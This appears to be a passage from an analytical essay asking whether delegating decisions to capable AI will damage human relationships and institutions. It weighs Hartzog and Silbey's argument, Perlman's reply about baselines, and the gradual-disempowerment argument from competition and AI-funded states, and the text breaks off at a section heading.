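# Would Relying on Highly Capable AI for Decisions Damage Human Relationships and Institutions?

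## What the prediction claims and what would count as damage

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps with choices that people once made alone or with other people's help. Someone in a failing relationship can describe it to a chatbot, and a government office can use software to flag benefit claims that look fraudulent. Some scholars of law, society and AI safety predict that, as AI grows more capable, people and organisations will let it make more of their decisions, and that this will damage human relationships and the institutions people depend on. Critics reply that courts, professional duties and ordinary caution will limit the damage, or that many institutions already work so badly that AI could improve them.

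The prediction sounds like a single claim. It is really a chain of four links, and each link needs the one before it:

1. Capability raises reliance. The better AI systems become, the more people and organisations use them to decide things.
2. Reliance displaces human judgement or contact. When an AI system takes over a task, some human exchange, practice or answerability disappears, even if the system does the task well.
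3. The displacement does damage. What disappears was worth having, and nothing as good takes its place.
4. Nobody repairs the damage in time.

A person can accept some claims in the chain and reject others. Pocket calculators made people rely on machines and do less arithmetic by hand, yet few would say that society is worse off as a result. Because the prediction requires every claim to hold, it deserves less confidence than any single claim. Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the full chain at about 41%. That figure is only a rough guide, since each claim can be partly true, and may hold in a hospital but not in a marriage.

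No single kind of empirical evidence covers all four links. Surveys and usage records show how often people consult AI, but seldom what the consultation replaced. Experiments can isolate displacement and some short-term harm, but most are too brief to show much about repair. Official inquiries examine real damage and what anyone did about it, but they cannot show how common failure is because they are opened only after something has failed. Theoretical arguments and expert forecasts can address all four links, but they rest on reasoning or opinion.

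### Delegation and consultation

"Reliance" is a loose term. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses a more precise one, "AI delegation", for when someone uses an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision and puts little effort into at least one of three things: verifying it, comparing it with alternatives, or thinking it over.

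Looking something up does not by itself count as delegation. A tenant who asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give is gathering information, but she delegates the decision if she asks whether to move out, reads "yes" and gives notice that evening. Acting on the answer about notice without checking it can be delegation too. Because the definition includes framing, someone who chooses for herself between two options has still delegated part of the decision if the chatbot supplied both and she never looked for a third.

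Few patients check a doctor's diagnosis. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno agree that people have long relied on experts, but they argue that relying on a chatbot is different. A patient can question a doctor, who is professionally responsible for the answer. A chatbot's reasoning is opaque, it may give one answer where an adviser would give a range of options, and the user may have no recourse if it is wrong. This contrast fits private use of chatbots better than official use, because a benefits office that acts on a system's output can still be answerable for the result, at least formally.

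The same researchers propose finding the point where consultation becomes delegation by watching what people do when an AI recommendation conflicts with their own earlier view, with expert advice or with an alternative that the experimenter presents. It would be a further sign of delegation if people searched less, spent less time on the options and asked for fewer second opinions.

Most of the available figures measure chatbot use, which is easier to measure than reliance on AI for decisions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. About half used chatbots. Among those with jobs, 38% used them for tasks at work, and one in ten of all adults used them for emotional support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University,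 found that 27% of adult internet users in the US used chatbots for personal or social purposes, which include amusement. Of these users, 38% had sought advice in the past six months on personal matters such as relationships or life choices, or roughly one adult internet user in ten. But 53% of the same group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, so the count depends a good deal on the wording of the question.

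The AI company Anthropic used an automatic classifier to search about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 for those in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. It found roughly 38,000, or 6%, not counting requests for facts or general opinions. Relationships accounted for 12% of the personal questions, well behind health (27%) and careers (26%), according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*.

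All these counts cover only what people asked, so they do not show whether a person who asked about leaving a partner then left, or whom else she talked to first. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that nobody yet knows how widespread delegation is. They add that research on older kinds of automation found that people under-used machines or stopped using them after seeing them make mistakes, as well as trusting them too much. Whether people come to rely on capable AI therefore has to be established case by case.

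### Four degrees of reliance

An AI system can give an opinion or act in someone's name. Two invented cases, one private and one official, show this range.

| Degree of reliance | Deciding whether to end a relationship | Deciding whom to investigate for benefit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A woman describes her quarrels to a chatbot, asks what she should consider, and makes up her own mind. | An officer asks a system what past fraud cases had in common, then picks the files herself. |
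| Recommendation with human sign-off | The chatbot recommends leaving and drafts a message. She reads it and presses "send". | The system flags claimants. An officer approves or rejects each investigation. |
| Automatic decision | She has resolved beforehand to do whatever the chatbot concludes. | The system opens investigations and stops payments before any officer sees the file. |
| Agent that deals with others | An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, tells her partner, answers his replies and bargains over the flat. | An agent writes to the claimant, demands documents, judges the answers and proposes a repayment plan. |

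The idea of an automatic decision doesn't apply well to private life, because a person can nearly always change her mind before acting. An office can make a decision automatic just by using a setting in its software.

Delegation can occur in any row. The woman who asks only for advice, but follows it without question, has delegated more than an officer who reads every flagged file and dismisses a third of them. Human oversight means that a person can check, change or stop a system's decisions. It achieves little if the officer lacks the time, information or incentive to disagree.

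Office rules matter here as much as software does. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI system that recommends how to divide work among staff. Under one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides. Under another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. The same output has far more influence when disagreeing with it means extra work. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be requiring an officer to write a justification for each flagged claimant she leaves alone. Yasseri and colleagues also distinguish trust from reliance, since employees may distrust a system but follow it because they have to.

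Reliance can rise without any gain in capability, so capability cannot be the whole explanation for rising reliance. An organisation can also reduce reliance by changing a rule, which gives some support to those who expect any damage to be repaired.

When an agent acts for someone, the displacement also affects people who never chose to use the system. The woman's partner loses the chance to ask her why, and she doesn't get the experience of having to answer. The claimant may never reach an official who knows the case.

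### Institutions, disruption and damage

The economist Douglass North described institutions as "the rules of the game" and organisations as groups of people with a common objective, such as firms, trade unions and political parties. The benefits office is an organisation. It works within the institution of social security, which consists of the rules of entitlement, the role of the case officer, the right of appeal and the shared expectation that an official who stops a payment can give a reason. The family is also an institution, though a particular couple is not.

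An office that treats claimants badly harms those claimants, but it harms the institution only if people elsewhere come to expect such treatment or the rules change to permit it. Yasseri and colleagues make a similar point about habits. A person may carry a way of talking from chatbots into dealings with other people, but a new social norm also requires shared expectations and reinforcement over many encounters. Only long-running studies could show such a habit becoming a norm.

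Nor is change the same as harm. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, describes social disruption as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium or an entrenched state of affairs, for instance in norms, institutions, concepts or relations. He lists seven features that make a technology more disruptive:

- the depth of its effects
- the range of domains they reach
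- their valence, or how strongly people feel about them
- their ethical importance
- the uncertainty they create
- their speed
- the difficulty of reversing them

None of the seven criteria requires that anyone end up worse off. Even for valence, delight counts as much as dismay. Hopster's examples of technologies that fit the criteria well include the printing press and electric lighting.

His later work is more negative about disruption. *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren, 2026) treats disruption as a burden in its own right, because it makes it harder for people to orient themselves by norms and to coordinate with one another, though the outcome may still be moral and social progress. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026) ties the benefits and harms partly to whether a group has the abilities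 and resources to adapt. For example, a claimant with a lawyer is better able to challenge a flag from fraud software than a claimant without one.

Damage can also occur with hardly any disruption. Suppose the benefits office keeps its staff, forms and appeals procedure, but the officers gradually forget how to judge a file. By Hopster's criterion of speed, this would barely count as disruption, so someone looking for upheaval would miss it.

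Damage therefore needs its own tests. A relationship is worse off when the people in it have less reason to trust each other, become less willing to make up after a quarrel, or lose the skill of talking through hard subjects. The end of a relationship is not damage in itself, since leaving a violent partner is a gain. For an institution, the signs of damage are that officials can no longer do or explain their work, nobody is accountable for decisions, or the institution loses legitimacy, meaning that the people affected no longer accept that it had the right to decide and did so properly. But falling trust in an office that never deserved it may mean that people have learned to judge it more accurately, and a lost skill matters only if someone still needs it, even if only to check the AI.

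The ability to correct errors should be assessed separately from accuracy, because it can decline while accuracy improves. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 people whom officers investigate are innocent, and appeals clear 15 of them. A new system picks out 12 innocent people per 100, but nobody can explain its choices, so appeals clear only 4. The system makes fewer mistakes but leaves 8 people wronged, compared with 5 under the officers.

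Any such verdict also depends on the baseline against which one compares AI's effects. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno insist on this, noting that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who have no affordable professional to ask. A system that stops payments without giving reasons is worse than social security as the law describes it, but it may be better than an office with a year's backlog and prejudiced officers. Without a chatbot, the woman with the failing relationship might have a wise friend to ask, or she might have nobody to turn to.

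### Weak and strong versions

The weak version of the prediction is that delegating decisions to AI will do some harm in some settings. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish that. The strong version is that the harm will be general and hard to reverse. Establishing that takes evidence from many fields and a reason to think that the usual means of repair will fail. The harm could also fall between these versions, for example if it were common but easy to undo, or permanent but confined to one profession.

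*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) clearly states the strong version of the prediction, which it calls "enfeeblement". In this account, people hand over one mental task after another, and each choice is sensible on its own. With less practice they lose skill, confidence and eventually the ability to notice when a recommendation is inappropriate, so they depend on AI more and practise still less. Meanwhile, organisations under competitive pressure automate decisions in hiring, lending and medicine, which removes the people who used to exercise judgement on others' behalf. Past some threshold, reversal becomes "practically impossible, even if the risks become apparent". Grey and Segerie class this as an accumulative risk rather than a decisive one such as the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes.

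Grey and Segerie describe a plausible mechanism. They hold satellite navigation responsible for weaker spatial reasoning, and the comparison makes the loss of skill easy to believe. The threshold is less secure, because they do not say where it lies or how a society could tell that it was close, and people can sometimes relearn a lost skill. Other writers give different reasons to expect lasting harm. The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI's design weakens institutions, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry about a feedback loop in which new models learn from people whose behaviour earlier models have shaped.

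The benefits office is a small example of why reversibility matters. If the office can switch the system off, find officers who still know how to judge a file, and reopen the cases that went wrong, the harm was real but fits the weak version of the prediction. If those officers have left and nobody can reconstruct why the system selected the people it did, switching it off will repair very little of the harm.

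## The argument that AI weakens institutions by design

The benefits office could lose the officers who know how to judge a file even if its software never breaks down and nobody misuses it. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that ordinary use of AI is enough to do this kind of damage, and that it threatens the law, universities, the press and civic life. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their article, published in the *UC Law Journal* in 2026, covers chatbots, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and software that makes decisions automatically.

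Without the rhetoric, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions last because experienced people pass on their expertise, because people can question decisions, and because members form bonds with one another.
2. The design of AI systems makes it easy to hand over skilled work, to automate choices, and to deal with a machine instead of a colleague.
3. People who are short of time and money will usually do what is easy.
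4. So AI wears institutions down in ordinary use.

The second premise relies on psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, a use that an object's properties suggest or make easy. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of a coffee mug, whose shape suggests lifting it to the mouth. Similarly, a chatbot that returns a finished answer in confident prose makes it easy to accept that answer. The user can still treat the answer as a rough draft, just as she can use the mug to hold pencils.

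### How ordinary use could do damage

On this account, a hospital's expertise includes what its doctors and administrators each know, but much of it lies in how they defer to one another and check one another's work. New staff learn this by working beside experienced colleagues. Once an AI system's output looks good enough to substitute for an employee's judgement, Hartzog and Silbey expect financial pressure to push the hospital to replace her. She then stops practising her skills, and no successor adapts what she knew to new circumstances.

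*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes a more cautious version of this claim, warning that organisations may become brittle if they replace people faster than they find ways to preserve judgement and institutional memory. A hospital that automates slowly and keeps training people might therefore avoid losing them.

Automation also removes chances to dispute decisions. Suppose an insurer uses an AI filter to choose which medical bills to pay. The patient learns that her costs have gone up, but not whether there was a good reason. The people who built the filter now decide who deserves treatment, and because nobody at the insurer has to state the rule, nobody can argue with it. Hartzog and Silbey add that an AI system cannot show moral courage because it has nothing to lose. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent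 American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm. But Petrov was supervising an automated warning system, so his story supports letting a person overrule the machine at least as well as it supports doing without the machine.

The charge that AI isolates people has the weakest evidence, at least for institutions, although the law professor Paul Horwitz thinks it is probably the hardest of the charges to dispute. He reviewed the article in April 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. One of the few figures Hartzog and Silbey offer comes from a study of "workslop", meaning AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the people who received it, 54% thought the colleague who sent it was less creative and 42% thought the colleague was less trustworthy. Because the study measured how people react to bad work, it doesn't show that colleagues who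 use AI well drift apart.

### Losing whether AI is right or wrong

Hartzog and Silbey argue that institutions lose whether AI is right or wrong, and they quote the computer in the film *WarGames*: "The only winning move is not to play." When AI is right, staff become less skilled and less valued, and the institution loses its most dependable way of keeping its knowledge up to date. When AI is wrong, someone has to spend time finding and fixing the mistake, or it spreads to other people.

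*The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains why loss of skill is hard to avoid when AI advice is usually correct. Deferring to the advice is rational in each decision, but repeated deference removes the practice through which people become experts. In the paper's model, people build expertise by working unaided on tasks that the tool cannot do. An officer who learned to judge files before the software arrived already has that expertise, but someone hired afterwards may never acquire it. Experiments are needed to measure how much skill people actually lose.

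The other half of the dilemma is weaker. Hartzog and Silbey call AI's "hallucinations", its confident false statements, mathematically inevitable. Some errors may be inevitable, but they could still be rare, and people make errors too. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* points out that lawyers already check everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so checking AI's work is already part of their job. That reply works as long as the amount of text doesn't grow beyond what competent people can check.

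The dilemma as a whole also seems to prove too much. A judge who relies on a law clerk's good memo gets less practice at legal research, and a bad memo wastes her time. By the same reasoning, courts would lose either way by employing clerks. The obvious difference is that the clerk learns from the work and may become a judge. So the important thing is that somebody still gets the practice, and a court that uses AI could arrange for that, for instance by making clerks write down their own view before they see the system's answer. The dilemma also shows only that there are losses either way, and the gains could still be larger.

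Still, the two halves are more worrying together, because a system that is nearly always right could leave very few people able to notice its mistakes.

### A tax bill and a prison sentence

Hartzog and Silbey use the courts to illustrate their whole argument. They ask the reader to imagine owing $100,000 in back taxes, with the government placing claims on the reader's home and earnings until the debt is paid. When the taxpayer objects, officials reply that a new AI system has been finding many such debts. They don't know exactly how it works, but they assume it is unbiased and makes no calculation errors. In a second example, a judge gives someone convicted of fraud a much longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended or similar offenders received. She explains that her AI system has balanced deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and public protection in a reliable but unknowable way.

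Both decisions fail as law. Nobody can explain them, so the state is using force without answering to the person it is used against. Nor can anyone tell whether the same rule would apply to the next taxpayer or defendant, which defeats equal treatment. Sentencing also depends on questions, such as whether the offender "takes responsibility", that require someone to weigh a person's story and cannot be reduced to probabilities. If such decisions became normal, the harm would spread beyond these two people to the courts. People would have less reason to accept the courts' authority, and judges would have no stated reasoning to criticise and improve on appeal.

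Some evidence supports the worry about unpredictability. Carissa Chen put 100 questions of historical legal interpretation to 16 commercial language models, in a project that involved more than 800,000 queries, according to Harvard Law School. She found the answers arbitrary and inconsistent over time. A court that relied on such a model could interpret the same statute differently within months, even if no judge had changed her mind. Human judges also disagree with each other, but they have to publish reasons that a higher court can examine.

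The weakness of the two stories is that they end before the taxpayer can challenge the bill in court or the defendant can appeal. Evidence on whether such checks work in practice has to come from official inquiries, such as those into the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The stories establish only that unexplained decisions are incompatible with the rule of law, not that courts will make them.

So far, most American courts have been reluctant to use generative AI. Only 17% of state courts use it, and 70% forbid employees to use AI tools for court business, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Bar associations or court systems in 38 states have issued rules or guidance for legal professionals. These figures are evidence against the idea that institutions simply do what a technology makes easy. They are less reassuring about older predictive software, such as the algorithms that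 inform bail and sentencing, which Hartzog and Silbey also warn about.

### Can AI only look backwards?

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI cannot adapt to new circumstances by itself, which would make losing human expertise matter more. They write that "AI can only look backwards". In their view, AI systems recombine what is in their training data and rarely produce a truly original idea.

Two mathematical results in 2026 disproved this as a general claim about AI. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well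 any efficient algorithm can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

A narrower version of Hartzog and Silbey's claim holds. They draw partly on the book *AI Snake Oil*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that predictive AI makes good predictions only "if nothing else changes". A system that learned to flag benefit fraud from old cases will go wrong when the entitlement rules change or fraudsters switch methods. The mathematical results don't remove this limitation, but it is a mistake to extend it from this kind of software to AI in general.

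Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no new observations of the world and other people or a computer can check it step by step. No one can check a legal ruling this way. When a judge decides whether an old ban on vehicles in a park covers delivery drones, a clever new reading of the rule isn't enough, because the decision also needs legitimacy. The stronger objection to AI judges is therefore about authority, and it would hold even if AI were more original than any lawyer. The proofs also don't settle whether mathematics as an institution is better off, which depends on how mathematicians cope with them.

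### Does the design settle the outcome?

Hartzog and Silbey are inconsistent about how certain the damage is. In their abstract, they describe AI as "likely to destroy" civic institutions. Elsewhere they call its harmful affordances inevitable once AI is everywhere, but in their conclusion they say the destruction depends on organisations embracing AI fully and carelessly.

The concept of affordance supports only the weakest of these versions. It can explain why one use is more likely than another, but the mug does not make anyone drink. The rest of the argument depends on the premise about human behaviour, which Hartzog and Silbey defend by saying that it would take superhuman willpower for everyone to resist AI's shortcuts indefinitely. They consider a framework by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson under which public offices would keep clear human accountability, make sure staff can verify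 AI's work, and use AI only where it doesn't weaken legitimacy. They reply that protective rules tend to get watered down wherever people have strong incentives to make money or finish work quickly.

That is a fair generalisation, but affordances can change. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, agree that judges may rely on language models uncritically, but they argue that the interface affects how judges use them. For example, judges could compare interpretations more easily if a tool set out competing readings of a contract instead of a single confident answer, which is easy to accept. González-Bailón (2026), in *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, argues that messy, unpredictable human behaviour shapes where a technology ends up, and that design alone cannot guarantee that an information system serves collective goals. The same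 reasoning implies that a system's design is not enough to guarantee that it defeats those goals.

One of the best counterexamples is in a footnote to Hartzog and Silbey's own article. Commercial legal databases once offered law schools cheap access on condition that they train students on the companies' platforms. Law schools responded by building free public databases of legal materials, even though money and convenience favored the companies' offer.

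Institutions can take a long time to adapt, however. According to a Lawfare discussion of work by the economic historian Paul David, factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings and change how they hired and trained workers. If the benefits office takes that long to learn to use AI well, which is roughly a whole career, every officer who worked without it will have retired. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes the loss of professional expertise as a collective action problem and leaves open whether institutions can be designed to keep producing experts. The evidence seems to fit that view better than the claim that the loss is inevitable.

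AI may also change some institutions without destroying them. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, expects universities to survive AI but warns that people may not like what they become.

### Relative to what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply in January 2026. His main objection is that Hartzog and Silbey never quite say what they are comparing AI with when they claim that it destroys institutions. In the abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, Perlman says that they seem to compare it with institutions as they ought to be, where courts guarantee accountability and universities pursue free inquiry. He argues that real institutions often fall short of this and that AI might fix some of their failings. According to Jotwell, Perlman disclosed that Claude helped to draft the reply, although nearly all the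 points were his own.

The courts are a good place to test his objection. According to the R Street Institute, 68% of American state courts were short of staff in the past year, and such shortages can keep people in jail longer while they await trial. In an interview with socialscience.international, the law professor Jason Schultz describes public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, as chronically overworked. AI can draft the kinds of motions a defender has filed many times before, though someone must still check them. Many people also use AI instead of hiring a lawyer. Perlman argues that for someone with no prospect of a lawyer, the relevant comparison is between imperfect help from AI and no help.

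Whether AI appears to weaken an institution can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 100 tenants have a good defence against eviction. Ten can afford a lawyer, and nine of those win. The other 90 represent themselves, and 18 win, so 27 tenants keep their homes. If those 90 use a chatbot, which makes mistakes, and 45 of them win, the total rises to 54, twice as many as before. But if every tenant had a lawyer, 90 would win, and by that standard the courts with AI still fail 36 tenants.

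If we compare AI with institutions as they are now, "AI destroys institutions" becomes smaller questions about which uses help and which do harm. Perlman's point is strongest for people who now get no help. It is weaker for the judge who hands down a sentence without explaining it, since defendants already have a human judge who can give reasons. Even there, a long wait for trial would reduce the current system's advantage, as the backlog did in the benefits office.

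Falling trust further complicates the baseline. Horwitz argues in Jotwell that people were abandoning institutional roles and rules long before chatbots. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters attacked the editor of the separate opinion section and the publisher gave way to them. On this view, AI is an "accelerant" of a decline that was already under way. If so, comparing institutions before and after AI would attribute to AI some decline that would have happened anyway. The right comparison is with what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. That comparison could also make AI's effect look worse, because crowded courts might eventually have forced governments to pay for more lawyers, and cheap chatbots could relieve that pressure.

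### Possible answers to Perlman

Hartzog and Silbey had already conceded that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. They claim that adding AI makes a weak institution weaker. They can also object that Perlman's eviction example considers only results, while their article is about the relationships and habits that give an institution its purpose and legitimacy. Horwitz also calls the baseline question "somewhat beside the point", though he grants that it draws attention to how far institutions had already decayed.

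*Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) gives some support to this answer. It predicts that institutions will come to describe complicated activities by their most visible output, because simple descriptions are practical and checking how someone did the work takes a lot of effort. Perlman himself provided a good test case in June 2026, when he shared a law review article that Claude Fable 5 had generated in less than an hour, as TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reports. Generating an article that quickly is an enormous gain if legal scholarship exists to produce articles, but it contributes very little to producing people who understand the law, if that is also a purpose of scholarship.

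Perlman could reply that the process people get with AI should also be compared with the process they actually get without it. A tenant who loses because she didn't know how to file a defence has not taken part in any deliberation. A chatbot that helps her appear in court with an argument may give her more of the process Hartzog and Silbey value, as well as a better chance of winning.

Silbey and Hartzog have a firmer answer where officials use AI to decide, because the duty to give reasons is part of what makes an official decision lawful. Greater accuracy cannot make up for having no one who can justify the decision and answer for it. They discussed this question with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in *Scaling Laws*).

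Horwitz suggests that the argument could also be defended by treating the dispute as one between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and precaution. If the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, acting before the evidence is complete makes sense. But a precautionary argument still requires some reason to think the harm is irreversible, and the proposed remedies don't match the severity of the predicted harm. Hartzog and Silbey recommend tackling inequality, reforming elections, acting locally, and banning practices such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. Neither ban would stop a judge from asking a chatbot what sentence to impose. The Jotwell review describes the remedies as almost afterthoughts.

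The March 2026 interviews point to a narrower position. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026), the two still maintain that the harm mostly comes from AI working as intended. But the conversation with Rozenshtein also covered the case for using tools built for particular institutions instead of general-purpose ones. These positions are consistent if the fault lies in the design of today's general-purpose products. In that case, the argument might not apply to an AI system built for courts that gave checkable reasons and left junior lawyers the work they learn from.

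In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who admired the article, proposed a different limit. He wanted the word "Generative" in the article's title because the critique fits current approaches better than it fits every possible kind of AI. That change would exclude two of the most convincing examples, the filter that denies medical bills and the software that scores defendants.

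Marcus also quotes Hartzog as saying that the article was planned as a sequel to a more hopeful essay on deepfakes, which argued that a crisis might push societies to repair their institutions. Hartzog and his co-author grew more pessimistic when they concluded that they had overestimated the appetite for safeguarding institutions. That conclusion is a political judgement, which an analysis of AI's design cannot establish.

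## Arguments from competition and from shared systems

Harm can also come from choices that are each sensible. An insurer may automate its claims department because its rivals have done so, or five employers may buy the same screening software because it is the most accurate on sale. Two arguments start from cases like these, and neither depends on badly designed AI or careless users, so fixing those problems would not be enough to prevent the harm.

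The argument from competition comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which holds that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems cannot run without them. People influence the systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because firms need staff and customers, and armies need soldiers who are willing to obey. If AI does the work instead, people lose the unintended influence and much of the deliberate kind, since a strike, for example, is no threat if the strikers' jobs no longer matter.

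On this account, competition causes people to be replaced by AI, even if no AI system seeks power. A firm that has a person check every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so it loses customers. States face similar pressure from military and economic rivals. Expecting automation can have the same effect. If a hospital expects AI to read its scans in ten years, it has less reason to train radiologists now, so it will need the AI by then. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to private life. An AI companion can offer limitless patience and affection, which few people can, so it competes with friends who are sometimes tired or busy.

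### A state that lives on AI profits

The argument is easiest to follow for a state that comes to raise most of its money from AI:

1. Firms replace employees with AI, and wages shrink as a share of national income.
2. The government collects less tax from workers, so it relies on taxing the profits that AI generates.
3. Its income no longer depends on having healthy, educated and cooperative workers. Schools become a cost that brings in little revenue.
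4. Citizens come to live on payments from the state. They could once withhold money from the government, but now the government can withhold money from them.
5. AI takes over much of policing, soldiering and administration. Fewer people are in a position to refuse an order, and surveillance makes it easier to stop a protest before it grows.
6. Elections continue, but ignoring the voters costs the government less than it used to.

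Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers and 20% from taxes on company profits. A general strike would threaten most of its revenue. If AI companies later supplied 80% of the revenue, the same strike would threaten about a fifth of it, and the government would have more to fear from a few companies moving abroad.

The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a state can ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The danger may be greater with AI, because oil-rich rulers still need human soldiers and officials. But it may also be smaller, because many of the countries that adopt AI will already have working elections and courts. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes wages heavily.

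Voting may also matter more than the argument allows. Pensioners do little paid work and have no jobs to strike from, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers, who expect to retire themselves and would object if the state abandoned their parents. Nobody has yet seen how a democracy treats its citizens when hardly any of them work.

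Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process would be hard to stop even if people noticed it, because economies, states and cultures affect each other, so a remedy in one can weaken people's position in another. Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would restore household incomes, but it would also create the dependence described in step 4. Regulating AI-made media might protect culture, but it would give the government more power over what citizens hear. AI companies could also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

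This is a reason to doubt that anyone will repair the damage in time, but it doesn't show that remedies must fail. For instance, citizens could own shares in AI companies directly, or a constitution could guarantee their payments. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about such ideas and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The main premises remain largely untested. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so step 1 had not shown up there when they wrote. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which could give some early warning. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another premise, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The mathematical results of 2026 make that premise easier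 to accept.

### Would competition really push people out?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes AI as "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society but isn't like a separate species with a will of its own. The essay distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them. In safety-critical fields, adoption trails capability by decades because organisations and regulators limit its pace. According to Aalborg University's summary for a course on AI governance, the essay also argues that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. In a later post, "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor added that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

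Slow adoption is a weaker objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* than it seems, because the paper already assumes gradual change. Extra decades would give institutions more time to adapt but wouldn't change the direction in which they are moving. The main disagreement is over whether people will keep control. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that keep people in charge to lose out to those that don't, but that depends on what the law and customers reward. A hospital that lets AI prescribe drugs without a doctor, for example, could lose more in lawsuits than it saves if courts hold it responsible for the AI's mistakes, so keeping the doctor may be the competitive choice.

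How fast people adopt AI varies a lot between fields. American state courts have been much slower than the public to take up generative AI, which fits the idea that consequential institutions move slowly. Hiring fits that idea less well. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, though many of these are simpler than a modern chatbot. A review in Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against the harms of AI already in use, and lists worker displacement among those harms.

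Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reply differently in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to something manageable. A price summarises what it took to make a loaf of bread, and a census category summarises a person. Each summary leaves out information, and some people gain from what is left out while others lose. Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect AI to solve some problems of government, worsen others and add new ones.

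Farrell and Shalizi doubt that a ruler could replace officials with AI that carries out orders. Much of officials' work is weighing goals that have no common measure, such as the needs of an army against those of civilians in wartime. Software can optimise only once someone has decided how much each goal counts. Rulers also struggle to get honest information. In China, officials have manipulated the statistics by which their superiors judge them, and they could try the same with the documents that an AI system reads. Repressing dissent also leaves a government with less data from which AI could learn to predict dissent.

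All this makes step 5 harder than it sounds. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be less controllable than critics fear or enthusiasts hope. Part of their case rests on the weaknesses of current models, such as a tendency to become incoherent during long reasoning, and could soon be out of date. The point about conflicting goals would still hold if models improved. But it shows only that somebody has to make political choices, and a small group of officials and company executives could be the ones making them.

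In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with bad so that the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated, but had trouble explaining how a technical-looking system was rigged against them. A benefit claimant whose file an AI system has summarised badly could have similar trouble explaining what went wrong, which would make an appeal harder to win.

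### When a better tool makes worse decisions

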